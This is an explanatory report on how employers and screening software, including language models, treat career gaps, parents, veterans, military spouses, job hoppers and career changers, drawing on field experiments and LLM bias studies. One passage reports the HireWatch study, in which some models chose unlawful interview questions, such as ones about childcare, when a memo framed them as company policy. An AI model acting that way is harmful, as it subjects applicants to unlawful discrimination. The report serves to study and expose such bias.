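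Employers' worry about lost skills probably explains part of the penalty for any long absence. The extra penalty that US employers impose on parents seems to come more from doubts about their commitment and availability. A language model could apply that extra penalty when a résumé says "full-time parent", but a screening program that uses only dates couldn't.

### Do people with gaps perform worse once hired?

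Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BiasLab*, know of no published study that establishes whether people with career gaps perform as well as others once hired. Researchers have mostly studied callbacks and wages.

Wages are a poor measure of job performance. According to The Conversation, Weisshaar and Tania Cabello-Hutt followed the work histories of about 6,000 Americans from age 22 to 50. Those with the most gaps earned up to 40% less at ages 45 to 50 than those who had worked continuously. They may have been less productive, but employers who distrust people with gaps would also offer them worse jobs and lower pay. Career interruptions also vary with gender, race and social class, which affect pay in other ways.

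Employers who use a gap filter are therefore relying on an untested belief. To test it, an employer could hide gaps from recruiters for a while and then compare the performance of hires with and without gaps. The comparison should use output where possible, since managers' ratings might reflect the same prejudice.

Software developers face the same lack of data, because a ranking model trained on a company's records can't learn how people with career gaps perform if the company never hired any.

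### Tests on language models in 2023

Veldanda, Grob and colleagues (2023), in *Are Emily and Greg Still More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, ran the most detailed test of how language models treat a caregiving gap. They took 334 real résumés of people in information technology, teaching or construction from a public collection. They made four versions of each, with names typical of Black men, Black women, white men and white women, for a total of 1,336. Then they added a sentence saying the applicant had spent the past two years on "an extended period of maternity/paternity leave" to care for two children below nursery-school age.

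The researchers gave the model each résumé with and without the sentence and asked whether it was appropriate for a job category, allowing only "yes" or "no" as an answer. Because they knew which category each résumé came from, they could count how often the model correctly said yes. This is the true positive rate:

true positive rate = correct "yes" answers / all résumés that belong to the category

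Suppose a model accepts 90 of 100 teachers' résumés as suitable for teaching, but only 75 of the same 100 once they mention parental leave. The true positive rates are 90% and 75%, so the gap is 15 percentage points. A fair model would have a gap near zero, since mentioning parental leave doesn't change anyone's profession.

Of the three main models, Anthropic's first Claude was significantly less likely to accept women who mentioned maternity leave. Google's Bard barely changed its answers. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 showed no significant difference for leave on this measure, but it did on a secondary measure of how often it correctly answered no. NYU's press release, *Women may pay a "MOM PENALTY" when AI is used in hiring*, makes the stronger claim that ChatGPT was consistently biased against parental career gaps, though less often than Claude.

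The researchers also tested Claude 2 and two sizes of Meta's Llama 2. These are the gaps for maternity leave, in percentage points, with an asterisk where the difference was statistically significant:

| Model | IT | Teaching | Construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 17.1* | 13.5* | 6.0 |
| Llama 2, smaller version | 1.8 | 5.8* | 5.3* |
| Llama 2, larger version | 0.4 | 2.0 | 1.8 |

Most of the study's largest gaps, those above 30 points, concern factors other than maternity leave. When Veldanda and colleagues ran the first Claude across all 24 job categories in the collection, IT workers lost about 6 points if their résumés mentioned maternity leave. Stating that the applicant was pregnant lowered the result by 28 points, and the gap between supporters of the two main US political parties was 47 points.

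The penalty for leave disappeared when the researchers had each model summarise a résumé first and then judge the summary. GPT-3.5 often omitted the leave from its summaries, but there was little sign of bias even when the summary mentioned it. Whether an employer using the same model penalised parents could therefore have depended on whether it had the model summarise résumés first, a design choice unrelated to parenthood.

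The inserted sentence is odd for a résumé because it is chatty, gives the number and rough age of the applicant's children, and implies that they still need care. The researchers took the style from online advice for returning mothers, but most applicants would just write "career break" with two dates, or nothing. They also left the work history unchanged, so some résumés presumably still listed a current job. That contradiction, or the personal detail, might have counted against applicants in a model's assessment.

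Some evidence supports the second possibility. The team used a technique that identifies words a model is more likely to produce for one version of a résumé than for the other. With Alpaca, a small open model, one reason for rejection was that the leave was irrelevant to the job and that mentioning it might count against the applicant. That reason could reflect bias against mothers or an objection to the résumé's style. Including a comparison group of résumés with an equally chatty but harmless sentence, such as one about a hobby, would have helped to distinguish the two.

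Researchers at the University of Melbourne also had ChatGPT score a set of equally qualified applicants after adding a parental leave gap to half of the résumés, according to HRM Asia's *Applying for a job?*. The researchers titled their own article *When it comes to jobs, AI does not like parents*.

The companies have replaced every model in the 2023 study several times, and later models can differ in the direction of their bias as well as its size. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), a test of race and gender bias, GPT-3.5 favoured men, while every model from 2024 or later either favoured women or treated men and women alike. Penalties for caregiving gaps may also have shrunk or reversed, but that has to be tested.

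### What do newer models do with a caregiving gap?

No published test appears to show how a model from 2025 or 2026 ranks résumés that differ only in a caregiving gap. Researchers have concentrated on race and gender. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) compares its work with nine selected earlier studies, which varied names, nationality, disability and outside activities but not time out of work.

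The nearest evidence comes from asking models about gaps directly. Guey and colleagues gave ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, the statement that a candidate with an employment gap performs as well on the job as one without, and the opposite statement, that such a candidate does not. Each model answered 720 times, 30 for each statement in each of 12 languages. The statements didn't give a reason for the gap.

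The researchers scored answers from −2 for strong disagreement to +2 for strong agreement. They reversed the sign for the negative statement, so a positive score always favours people with gaps, and then took the average. GPT-5.2 scored 1.71 on the positive statement and 1.85 on the negative one:

(1.71 + 1.85) / 2 = 1.78

Gemini 3 Flash averaged 1.54 and Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 0.99, while DeepSeek V3.2 had the lowest average, 0.34. All ten models' average scores favoured people with gaps, but three models were less consistent across questions. Alibaba's Qwen3, for instance, scored 1.27 for rejecting the claim that people with gaps do worse but −0.21 on the claim that they do equally well, so it leaned towards disagreeing with both.

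GPT-5.2 came close to strong agreement on a question that nobody has answered with data. An employer who asks a chatbot whether career gaps matter will probably get a reassuring reply. That reply may be correct, but its confidence isn't based on any study of job performance.

A model's answers can endorse equal treatment while its rankings put people with gaps at the bottom of a list. The statement is about how people perform on average, whereas a screener has to choose between particular résumés for a particular job. If the job requires recent experience, a model could score a returning parent lower on that requirement without treating the gap itself as a fault. Losing a few points may put an applicant below where the recruiter stops reading. Guey and colleagues caution that their scores describe reactions to a statement, not behaviour in a hiring process.

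Research on other traits is a reason to take that caution seriously. Keita and colleagues cite earlier research showing that models that pass direct tests for bias can still show stereotypes when they compare two candidates. In their own experiment, five models, most of them older, estimated salaries 1% to 3% higher for male versions of the same résumés. The jobs the models recommended to men and women differed only slightly in seniority, so a test based on those recommendations alone would have missed most of the problem.

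Newer models still associate childcare with women. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026) reports that when models give advice on negotiating a job offer, about 80% of their suggestions to ask for childcare support go to women. This doesn't necessarily lower anyone's ranking, but it means that models may associate a mother's résumé with childcare when they would not do so for a father's.

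An employer's instructions can matter more than a model's default behaviour. In *HireWatch*, Nghiem, Kostylew and Kolt (2026) asked 18 models to pick interview questions from a list in which a quarter were unlawful under US federal law. Given only a job description, no model chose unlawful questions more than 6.6% of the time. When a memo presented personal questions as company policy or an insurer's requirement, the worst models chose them more than 40% of the time. A question about childcare arrangements was among the unlawful ones chosen most often. Some newer models did much better, and GPT-5.4 chose unlawful questions only 0.6% of the time under the insurer's memo. An employer who tells a screener to favour "uninterrupted" careers might likewise get a very different ranking from one who doesn't mention gaps.

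Researchers could run a proper test cheaply by taking real résumés and changing the dates to open an 18-month gap before the application, while keeping total experience the same. One version would leave the gap unexplained, another would attribute it to a layoff and a third to childcare. A current model would then rank these versions and the original résumés against other applicants for a real posting. The researchers would count how often each version ranked above the point where a recruiter would likely stop reading. Comparing the layoff and childcare versions would show whether the model's rankings depend on the reason for an absence, as US employers' responses did in Weisshaar's experiment, or only on its length.

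## Does military service hurt job applicants, and does software make it worse?

In the United States, military service usually doesn't hurt job applicants and sometimes helps them. In most field experiments there, employers responded to veterans at least as well as to similar civilians, although combat experience alone gave no such advantage. But screening software that compares words can give a veteran a low score for describing relevant work in military terms, even if the employer is eager to hire veterans. It is hard to find out how often this happens.

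### What US employers do

How employers treat veterans depends a lot on the job they did in the military. For *A Great Place to Start?*, Kleykamp (2009) faxed fictitious résumés to New York employers advertising entry-level jobs. The résumés differed only in whether the work experience was military or civilian. Veterans who had done administrative work in the Army got callbacks at least as often as civilians, and black veterans with this experience got them more often than black civilians. Veterans of the combat arms, such as the infantry, got fewer callbacks than administrative veterans and were not preferred over civilians. Few applicants got a callback, so the comparisons between smaller groups are uncertain.

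In a second experiment, reported in *Women's Work after War*, Kleykamp (2010) sent three matched résumés to each of 600 employers in a large Midwestern city. One applicant had spent four years as an Army personnel specialist, with service in Iraq. The other two had done similar work as civilian human-resources clerks, one with a high-school diploma and one with a college degree. None of the jobs required a degree.

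| Applicant | White women's names (306 employers) | Black women's names (294 employers) |
|---|---|---|
| Veteran | 7.4% | 7.5% |
| Civilian with high-school diploma | 4.8% | 5.6% |
| Civilian with college degree | 3.4% | 4.0% |

The veteran's closest match is the high-school graduate, and the difference in callbacks between them was not statistically significant. Among white applicants, the difference was about eight callbacks. The veteran's only significant lead was over the college graduate, whom employers may have thought overqualified. Kleykamp concludes that employers have a "marked preference" for female veterans, but the results are better evidence that employers don't penalise them.

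A much larger study, *Intersecting Biases* (Ameri, Kurtzberg and colleagues, 2025), did find a preference for veterans over non-veterans. It combined a field experiment on more than 6,000 customer-service jobs with a laboratory experiment and a study of people's attitudes. The main reason was that people trusted veterans' skills and training more. The preference held even for veterans with disabilities.

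Employers have some reason for that trust. The US military tests recruits, takes few without a high-school diploma and requires a waiver for anyone with a felony conviction. An honourable discharge shows that the person then met its standards for several years. Kleykamp suggests that this information helps black applicants most, because employers are otherwise more likely to doubt their reliability. The New York results fit that idea, but the Midwestern experiment found no significant difference by race.

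Employment statistics are less useful for judging what private employers think of veterans, because they also count jobs with public employers, which explicitly favor veterans in hiring. In census data for 2005 to 2007, Kleykamp found that young female veterans who had left the military more than a year earlier were about twice as likely as other working women to have a public-sector job.

### Reservists may have to leave again

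Reservists usually have civilian jobs and train part-time, but the government can call them up for full-time duty. Their employers must take them back afterwards. *The Effect of Potential Activations on the Employment of Military Reservists* (Figinski, 2017) found that current reservists were 10.7% less likely than former ones to be invited to an interview. The experiment used 8,000 résumés, sent in 2012 and 2013 for sales, customer service and office jobs, according to Bennett's *Military Reservists Are Illegally Being Blocked By Employers*.

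Past service in the reserves was an advantage. In a companion paper, Figinski (2019), in *Do Employers Favor those with Military Experience in the U.S. Reserve Forces?*, found that it raised the chance of an interview request by 19% compared with no military experience. If the two percentages can be combined, and people who never served are set at 100, former reservists score 119 and current ones score:

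119 × (1 − 0.107) = 106

On this rough calculation, current reservists still do slightly better than people who never served. Employers seem to value military experience but dislike the prospect of an absence, much as the Belgian recruiters worried about carers' availability. The law forbids employers from treating reservists worse because of that worry.

### Which jobs do people think suit veterans?

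Even people who admire veterans may steer them towards certain kinds of work. *Military veterans are typecast as agentic but unfeeling* (Dolan, 2019) describes experiments by Steven Shepherd, Aaron Kay and Kurt Gray. Participants thought veterans were good at planning and self-control but less able to feel emotion. In one experiment, 396 people judged veterans better suited to technology than to mental-health work, even when the résumé mentioned humanitarian work. The researchers got the same result with 709 people whose jobs involved management or hiring.

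In three further experiments with 1,069 participants, people thought veterans, compared with non-veterans, were more likely to succeed as dishwashers and prep cooks than as restaurant servers. In an experiment with 298 people, the stereotype had no negative effect when the résumé included work with animals at a humane society.

Ameri and colleagues found that employers favoured veterans for customer service jobs, even though these also involve working with people. This finding and that of Shepherd's team can both be true, because Shepherd's team asked which jobs suit a veteran, while employers in the field experiment were choosing among people who had already applied. A manager could think a veteran would make a better cook than waiter and still prefer that veteran to the other applicants for a waiter's job. The stereotype might do more harm when a recruiter, or a program that recommends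 jobs, decides which vacancies to suggest to a veteran.

### Why a Russian study found a penalty

Results from other countries are mixed. *The impact of military work experience on later hiring chances* (Baert and Balcaen, 2013) compared military experience with civilian experience in similar jobs in Belgium and found no clear difference in how employers responded. In Russia, Sergey Alexeev found a large penalty for men who had volunteered to fight in Ukraine.

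Alexeev sent 60 pairs of fictitious CVs to vacancies on two Russian job sites. Both men in each pair had served as army privates, one as a conscript and the other as a volunteer in the war. The conscripts received 33 positive replies (55.0%) and the volunteers 22 (36.7%), Alexeev reports in *The Kremlin's veteran hero cult stops at the workplace door*. The experiment can't explain the difference, according to PRIO, the Oslo peace research institute that owns the journal that published the study. Employers may have worried about trauma or their own reputation, or disapproved of men who chose to join the war.

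The penalty may be smaller than it looks. Alexeev's *A Study on Ukraine War Veterans* (2025), the current registry entry for the experiment, sets a maximum of 300 pairs but calls for stopping after any batch of 20 if the evidence of a penalty is strong enough. Stopping early in this way tends to exaggerate an effect, because a chance run of strong results can end the study.

Alexeev's accounts of the experiment also conflict. The article dates the fieldwork to May–August 2025 and both men's service to 2022 and 2023. But an earlier version of the registry entry, *State Heroes, Social Pariahs* (2025), last updated on 8 May 2025, already reported the same 18.3-point difference. It dated the fieldwork to September–December 2024 and the conscripts' service to 2018 and 2019. If those service dates are right, the conscripts had been out of the army for longer, which could account for some of their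 advantage.

These results are consistent with the American ones, because Alexeev didn't include applicants who had never served. Conscription is routine for Russian men, so an employer learns something extra from knowing that someone volunteered for this war. The US has had no conscription since 1973, and employers there were comparing veterans with civilians. Attitudes also change from one war to the next. Kleykamp cites a 1984 experiment in which American managers were less willing to recommend a Vietnam veteran than an equally qualified applicant.

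### A supply sergeant applies to a warehouse

Now suppose that the employer has nothing against veterans but scores résumés by their keyword overlap with the posting. A fictional Army supply sergeant applies to be a warehouse supervisor. The posting contains five terms:

| Term in the posting | Résumé in military terms | Résumé after translation |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | Warehouse | Warehouse |
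| Inventory control | Property accountability | Inventory control |
| Shipping and receiving | Issue and turn-in | Shipping and receiving |
| Staff supervision | Squad leadership | Staff supervision |
| Forklift licence | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The overlap rises from 1/5 (0.20) to 4/5 (0.80), although the sergeant's experience is the same. With a 75% cut-off, like the one reported in Enhancv's interviews with recruiters, the software would reject the first version and pass the second. Of the first version's four mismatches, three are differences in vocabulary, and only the missing forklift licence is a real difference between the applicant and the job.

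Embeddings should reduce the problem. A current language model may also correctly interpret the job title "supply sergeant", but it could still misinterpret a rare code or abbreviation. People make these mistakes too. For example, a recruiter who has never served may not know what "issue and turn-in" means.

Military service shouldn't trigger a filter for career gaps, because it is paid work with start and end dates, but a long job search after discharge could.

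### Official tables that translate military jobs

The US armed forces identify jobs by code. In the Army, 92Y means unit supply specialist. The forces have more than 3,000 codes for enlisted occupations and specialties. The Labor Department has its own codes for civilian occupations, and the government publishes tables, called crosswalks, that link the two systems. The crosswalks are mainly for service members looking for work, but screening software could also use them to look up 92Y, find the linked civilian occupations and compare their duties with the job posting.

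The quality of the links between military and civilian jobs matters. *Translating Military Skills to Civilian Employment*, by Solutions for Information Design, describes a better crosswalk that a contractor tested for the Labor Department in about 2013. The pilot covered 68 military occupations that employed 57% of enlisted personnel. Analysts compared the duties of military and civilian jobs, then asked experts from each service to correct the results. The new crosswalk had 962 links for these occupations, or 14.1 each, compared with 100, or about 1.5 each, in the existing one.

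More links give veterans more jobs to consider, but many of them are loose. Only 382 are "directly related", which generally means the two jobs share about 80% of their duties. The other 580 can be based on a single important task. Software that gave every link equal weight would credit some veterans with experience they don't have.

Official job descriptions can mislead as well. The Army's description of a signal support specialist mentions computer networks, so the analysts first linked the job directly to network administration. They downgraded the link after an Army expert told them that these soldiers do little computer work day to day. The old table listed the Air Force's munitions staff as explosives workers, though most of their work is closer to logistics.

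Simple keyword matching did far worse. The Navy's code for a damage controlman, a sailor who fights fires and keeps a ship watertight, is DC. When someone typed "DC" into one tool, it returned jobs in Washington, DC, including "Sales Specialist Cardiology". Solutions for Information Design judged automated matching much less accurate than matching by trained analysts, but that was years before today's language models.

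Better translation can't remove every difference. Military mechanics often replace a broken part that a civilian mechanic would diagnose and repair, so they may lack experience that a garage needs. Twelve of the 68 occupations, including infantryman and machine gunner, had no direct civilian equivalent. This may be why combat veterans did worse than administrative ones in New York.

Formal requirements are another obstacle. Some service members do senior work at a lower rank and with less education than a civilian employer would demand. A knock-out rule that requires a degree would reject those without one, even if the software interpreted their experience correctly.

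### How often does software reject veterans?

The studies described here don't measure whether screening software makes things worse for applicants with military service. Kleykamp's résumés arrived by fax, so screening software probably had little effect on the results. The other field experiments recorded only employers' replies. Solutions for Information Design examined crosswalks and job-search tools, not employers' screening systems.

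Much of what circulates on the subject comes from firms that sell résumé services, as the claim about 75% of résumés did. Ameri and colleagues found a preference for veterans in customer service, so software probably wasn't rejecting them wholesale there, but a veteran whose résumé is full of codes and abbreviations could still have trouble.

A language-model screener might also have absorbed stereotypes about veterans. Makovska, Zakharchenko and Ostafiichuk (2026), in *WarBias*, tested six fairly small open models for stereotypes about veterans and people displaced by war. They wrote the test in Ukrainian and used a language model to translate it into English. It includes 598 items about veterans, each with a stereotype and a sentence that counters it. For every sentence x, the researchers made a neutral version, xₙ, by replacing "veterans" with "people". They then compared how probable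 the model found the two versions:

association = log p(x) − log p(xₙ)

Suppose that changing the subject from people in general to veterans triples the probability a model gives to a stereotyped sentence, but only doubles the probability it gives to the opposing sentence. That item counts as a preference for the stereotype. A model with no overall leaning would show that preference in about half the items.

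Three of the six models preferred stereotypes about veterans in 59% to 65% of the Ukrainian items, while Meta's Llama 3.1 preferred them in only 42%. In English, none of the models preferred the stereotypes overall, and one leaned against them, though nobody had yet checked the English translation. An employer who screens applications in Ukrainian shouldn't rely on a bias test done in English.

*WarBias* measures whether models prefer one sentence over another, which may have little effect on how they rank applicants. It didn't include résumés or have the models choose between applicants. The benchmark also counts flattering generalisations as stereotypes, such as the idea that everyone in a group is a natural leader of civilian teams. A model that applied this stereotype to veterans might rank them too high.

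### Military spouses and the gaps between moves

Software that relies on dates is more likely to cause trouble for military spouses, most of whom are women. Military families move 3.6 times as often as civilian ones, according to *Military Spouse Employment Landscape* (2025), from Syracuse University's Institute for Veterans and Military Families (IVMF). After a move, spouses take 29 weeks on average to find a job, and their income falls by 32%, according to IVMF's *Planning to Pivot* (2026).

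A job search of average length after one move would therefore be enough to trigger a gap filter set at six months, or about 26 weeks. Some very long searches may raise that average, and many spouses will find work sooner. But someone who moves repeatedly risks a new gap each time.

The jobs that military spouses hold between career gaps can also count against them. Spouses often take work below their qualifications because it is flexible or easy to leave when orders arrive, according to Navy Times' *Military spouses can find jobs. Keeping careers is the hard part* (2026). Software that gives most weight to recent job titles would underrate these applicants.

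It is less clear how much employers discriminate against applicants for being military spouses. Nearly half of 500 spouses surveyed by the job-listing firm FlexJobs and the organisation Blue Star Families said they had detected discrimination while looking for work, HR Dive reports. But those answers are partly guesses, and spouses also face long absences from work and small job markets around many bases.

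The University of Maryland's *Public and Employer Evaluations of Military Spouses Seeking Work* describes a project that Kleykamp and colleagues designed to separate these causes, using a survey experiment, employer interviews and a correspondence study in four cities. The project distinguishes a military spouse's past moves from the moves that employers expect her to make in future. A gap filter can penalise her only for past moves. To hold future moves against her, an employer would have to know or guess that she is married to someone in the military.

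## How does screening treat career changers and people without standard job histories?

Employers penalise some unusual careers heavily and others hardly at all. In the United States, a year in a job below the applicant's skill level reduces callbacks about as much as a year of unemployment, while a year of temporary work probably reduces them less. Software can add its own penalty, for example by requiring certain job titles or favouring common career paths, but some designs help people with varied careers.

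### Part-time, temporary and low-level jobs

Pedulla (2016), in *Penalized or Protected?*, tested how employers react to the kinds of jobs that military spouses and many other people take when they can't find a standard one. Between November 2012 and June 2013 he sent 2,420 fictitious applications to 1,210 vacancies in sales, bookkeeping, project management and office administration in five US cities. Every applicant had a degree and about six years of ordinary experience. They differed in gender and in what they had done for the past 12 months. An earlier draft by Pedulla gives the callback rates:

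| Past 12 months | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time job at skill level | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| Temporary agency work | 7.1% | 8.3% |
| Part-time job | 4.8% | 10.9% |
| Job below skill level | 4.7% | 5.2% |
| Unemployed | 4.2% | 7.5% |

Part-time work more than halved men's callbacks but didn't reduce women's. A likely reason, based on earlier psychological research that Pedulla cites, is that people tend to assume a woman works part-time because of her family and a man does so because nobody would give him a full-time job. But employers in Weisshaar's experiment rarely called back mothers who had left work altogether. Employers may accept women working shorter hours for their families but not taking a complete break, though no single experiment has compared the two.

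The results for temporary work are less clear. The ten groups averaged about 240 applications each, so the gap between women who had temped and women in full-time jobs is roughly five callbacks. The differences between temps and either full-time workers or the unemployed were not statistically significant.

Jobs below the applicant's skill level hurt both men's and women's chances of a callback. Taking shop work after a layoff to avoid a résumé gap would get someone past a gap filter, but applicants in such jobs had a callback rate of 5.0%, against 5.9% for the unemployed (men and women combined). Hensvik and Adermon (2020), in *Gig-Jobs*, cite US experiments in which low-level interim jobs also reduced callbacks for college-educated women.

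Hensvik and Adermon ran an experiment on gig work, meaning jobs people get through a digital platform. In 2018 they sent 9,987 applications to Swedish employers whose vacancies required no experience or higher education. The applicants were young men a year out of school who were working for a well-known gig company, doing a similar job for an ordinary employer, or unemployed.

Among applicants with Swedish-sounding names, gig work raised the callback rate by about 2 percentage points compared with unemployment, and an ordinary job raised it by about twice as much. Only the effect of the ordinary job was statistically significant. Applicants with Arabic-sounding names got callbacks about half as often, 10% against 19%, and neither kind of work improved their chances. Employers may have ruled them out whatever their experience. They may also have held unemployment against these applicants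 less because they blamed it on a hostile job market.

Human readers probably made most of the decisions in both experiments. Hensvik and Adermon applied only by email, and Pedulla skipped vacancies that required a long application on the employer's own website, where applicants often face knock-out questions. The penalties Pedulla found therefore can't simply be attributed to software.

### Job hopping

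Employers often dislike frequent job changes, but how much they mind depends on the occupation. In *Job History, Work Attitude, and Employability* (2015), Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues sent pairs of applications for administrative and clerical jobs. One applicant had held several short jobs and the other had spent a similar period with one firm. The applicant with fewer changes had a callback rate 40% to 50% higher, according to Springwise. HR professionals who saw the same résumés thought the job hopper was less reliable, less patient and less of a team player.

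Cohn and colleagues tested the belief that frequent job changers work less hard. In their laboratory job market, seven people played firms and ten played workers, who could choose how hard to work. Workers who changed firms less often did work harder. When the researchers forced everyone to find a new partner, workers with fewer past changes earned 53% more.

This laboratory evidence about job changes is stronger than any produced for the belief that people with career gaps perform worse. However, the experiment excluded most of the reasons people change jobs, such as following a spouse or finishing a contract. Workers differed in value only in how well they cooperated, so a history of job changes was bound to be more informative than it is on a real résumé.

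Hollister, Denier and St-Denis (2025) ran a newer US field experiment using applicants with three levels of past job mobility. Frequent movers had changed employer every 20 to 28 months, according to McGill Delve's *The truth about job hopping*. Employers penalised frequent movers who applied for jobs in human resources, financial reporting, marketing and IT, but for software tester jobs they penalised applicants with very stable careers.

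The result reversed only for software testers, one of five occupations, so that finding needs to be replicated. But even the other results are weak support for a single company-wide rule on job hopping. A rule requiring two years per job would pass someone who stayed 25 months and reject someone who stayed 23, regardless of what employers in that occupation cared about.

### Former founders

Having founded a company can count against an applicant too. Kacperczyk and Younkin (2022), in *A Founding Penalty*, found that it significantly reduced men's chances of an interview but carried no comparable penalty for women. Employers they surveyed doubted that founders would be committed or fit in, but had fewer of these doubts about female founders.

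Another experiment covered 2,400 US software-engineering vacancies. Former founders got 43% fewer callbacks than other applicants, and those whose companies had succeeded got 33% fewer than those whose companies had failed. Employers seem to worry more that a successful founder won't settle into an ordinary job than that founders lack ability, since success should have eased doubts about ability.

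Findings differ on whether former founders' gender affects the penalty they face. The software-engineering experiment found no difference between men and women, while Smith School of Business' *How Much is the Experience of Female Founders Worth* describes research in which women faced a larger penalty. The evidence that employers often distrust former founders is stronger than the evidence that they distrust one sex more.

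### Missing degrees and changes of field

Field experiments provide little evidence about applicants without a degree, partly because researchers usually avoid the question. Pedulla gave all his applicants degrees, and Hensvik and Adermon chose jobs that didn't need one. A degree didn't help Kleykamp's civilian applicants in the Midwest, but those jobs didn't require one either. Taking longer to graduate seems to matter little. In one US experiment, the response rate for applicants who took six years to finish a bachelor's degree was only 0.4 percentage points lower than for those who took four, a difference that could be due to chance.

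No correspondence study appears to have isolated the effect of changing fields. Such a study would be hard to design because a nurse who applies for a data job differs from a career analyst in skills as well as career history. Researchers would need to give both applicants the same amount of relevant experience and vary only what came before it.

### Rules about titles and time in a role

Software can reject these applicants before an employer has considered them. Suppose a payroll clerk has worked for three years on six consecutive six-month contracts, and an employer's rule requires two years in one role. If she lists each client company as her employer, the software finds no job longer than six months and rejects her. If she lists the temp agency as her employer for all six contracts, some parsers will merge them into one three-year job, and she passes.

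In *JobHop v2*, Johary, Bied and colleagues (2026) used software to turn résumés into career data. The software merges neighbouring entries only when the job title and company match and the dates run on from each other. It also extracts whether each job was full-time or part-time, temporary or permanent, and employed or freelance. Recording these details doesn't penalise anyone, but an employer could base a screening rule on them.

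Rules that filter by job title cause a similar problem. A founder who did her own bookkeeping for five years may have "Owner" as her only job title, so a rule that searches for "Bookkeeper" will miss her. A degree requirement likewise screens out people who learned on the job instead. Match scores are less absolute, but a career changer, like the supply sergeant, has difficulty describing relevant work in another field's vocabulary.

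Parasurama, Leung and Koppman (2025), in *Applying While Black*, point out that equal treatment can still contribute to racial disparities if applicants' backgrounds already differ by race. For example, if one group has had to rely more on short contracts, requiring everyone to have spent a minimum time in a role will exclude more of that group's members.

### Models that predict the next job

A career-sequence model treats a career as an ordered list of occupations and estimates which occupation comes next. Developers build these models mainly for job recommendation and career advice, but an employer could also use them to rank applicants by how likely the open job is to be their next one.

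Rare careers are a problem for these models even when the dataset is large. Johary and colleagues compiled 355,315 careers, containing about 2 million jobs, from résumés held by the Flemish public employment service. They sorted the jobs into 3,007 occupations, which allow about 9 million possible pairs of one job followed by another. The careers contain only about 1.6 million moves, so more than 80% of the possible pairs can't appear in the data. If a model considers two previous jobs instead of one, there are about 27 billion possible sequences.

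Preparing the data can remove more of the unusual cases. The employment service blanked out uncommon words to protect privacy. Johary and colleagues dropped résumés with more than 20 jobs as probable parsing errors, and assigned no occupation to 6.9% of jobs because their classifier's confidence was too low. These choices are sensible for a research dataset, but they would exclude a freelancer who listed 21 contracts.

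Suppose a dataset includes 2,500 statisticians, of whom 1,000 next became data analysts, and 5,000 nurses, of whom four did. A next-job model would estimate these probabilities:

statistician to data analyst = 1,000 / 2,500 = 40%

nurse to data analyst = 4 / 5,000 = 0.08%

If the employer ranks applicants for the analyst job by how common their career move is, the statistician scores 500 times as high as the nurse. That score doesn't measure how well either person would do the job. More data wouldn't help the nurse, because it would only make the estimate of how rarely nurses become analysts more precise.

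Now suppose the employer instead uses a model that predicts success in the job. Of the 1,000 former statisticians, 600 did well (60%), as did three of the four former nurses (75%). Four cases are very weak evidence that nurses do better. The 95% confidence interval, a range of true success rates that fit the data reasonably well, is 57% to 63% for statisticians and 19% to 99% for nurses.

Developers often deal with small groups by pulling their estimates towards the overall average:

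estimate = (successes + k × average) / (cases + k)

The constant k sets the strength of the pull, as if the developer had added k imaginary people who perform at the average rate. With k = 20 and an average success rate of 40%, the estimates are:

statisticians = (600 + 8) / 1,020 = 60%

nurses = (3 + 8) / 24 = 46%

The statisticians' estimate barely moves, while the nurses fall from first place to second. This is usually good statistics, because a group of four with a high success rate has often just been lucky. It can also protect unusual applicants, since if all four nurses had done badly, the formula would still have given the next nurse an estimate of 33% instead of zero. However, it puts unusual applicants who really are strong at a disadvantage.

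If former nurses kept succeeding three times out of four, their estimated success rate would overtake the statisticians' after 28 cases, at (21 + 8) / 48, or 60.4%. But an employer who follows the ranking may never hire the 24 additional nurses needed to show this. Large models don't use this exact formula. They use information from similar careers, which helps a former nurse only if the model measures similarity in a useful way.

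### Amazon's abandoned tool

Amazon's recruiting tool is the best-known case of a model learning from past résumés. Reuters reported in October 2018 that an Amazon team had started work on it in 2014 to rate applicants from one to five stars. The team trained its models on résumés the company had received over ten years, mostly from men. By 2015 Amazon had realised that the ratings for technical jobs were biased against women. The models marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés that contained the word "women's", for instance in the name of a chess club.

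Amazon's engineers made the models neutral to those terms, but couldn't be sure the models wouldn't discriminate in other ways. The company disbanded the team by early 2017 and said its recruiters had never used the tool to evaluate candidates.

The known failures of Amazon's experimental hiring models concern gender, not career paths, but the same process could harm career changers. According to Reuters, the models gave little weight to common technical skills and favoured verbs such as "executed" that appeared more often on male engineers' résumés. A model like that could reward people for writing like past applicants in the field, which newcomers are less likely to do. Amazon's team also built 500 models for different jobs and locations. Splitting the data that finely would leave each model with even fewer examples of any rare background.

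### When only the presentation changes

People with complicated careers often have to explain them, perhaps in a paragraph instead of a list of jobs. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) tested whether such differences affect how language models screen résumés when the candidate's qualifications stay the same.

The researchers invented 102 candidates, six for each of 17 occupations, at three levels of competence. They wrote each candidate's résumé as a bulleted list, then made four more versions: one wordier, one arranged in paragraphs, one polished in the style of AI writing, and one garbled as if a program had extracted the text badly. An automatic check threw out versions that had lost a required fact or gained a skill.

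Six small open models, from families such as Llama and Mistral, scored every résumé separately. Chen and Xiao then compared candidates two at a time and counted how often the result changed when both résumés switched to a new style. The result changed in 28.5% to 45.6% of comparisons, depending on the model. The most accurate model, a version of Llama 3.1, scored the stronger candidate higher 78% of the time, but 29.6% of its decisions still changed with the style.

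Those figures probably overstate the harm. The candidates in a fifth of the pairs were equally qualified by design, the count includes changes from a tie to a narrow preference, and some changes corrected a mistake. But both résumés in a pair always had the same style. A real applicant with an awkwardly formatted résumé competes against people with tidy ones, so presentation could matter more than it did in the test.

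For one of the weaker models, garbled text changed 47% of decisions and extra wordiness changed 25%. Simple keyword methods changed only 4% to 5% of their decisions, but they picked the stronger candidate only about half the time. They were stable partly because the test kept many of the job's key phrases in every version. Chen and Xiao didn't vary career paths or test the large commercial models that employers can now use, which may be steadier.

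### A system that ignores dates

The matching tool that Brännström and colleagues studied at a recruitment firm ignores dates, so it can't penalise short jobs or gaps, and a varied career gives it more to match. The only possible source of unfair treatment they found within the tool was its adjustment for distance, which favours people who live near the employer.

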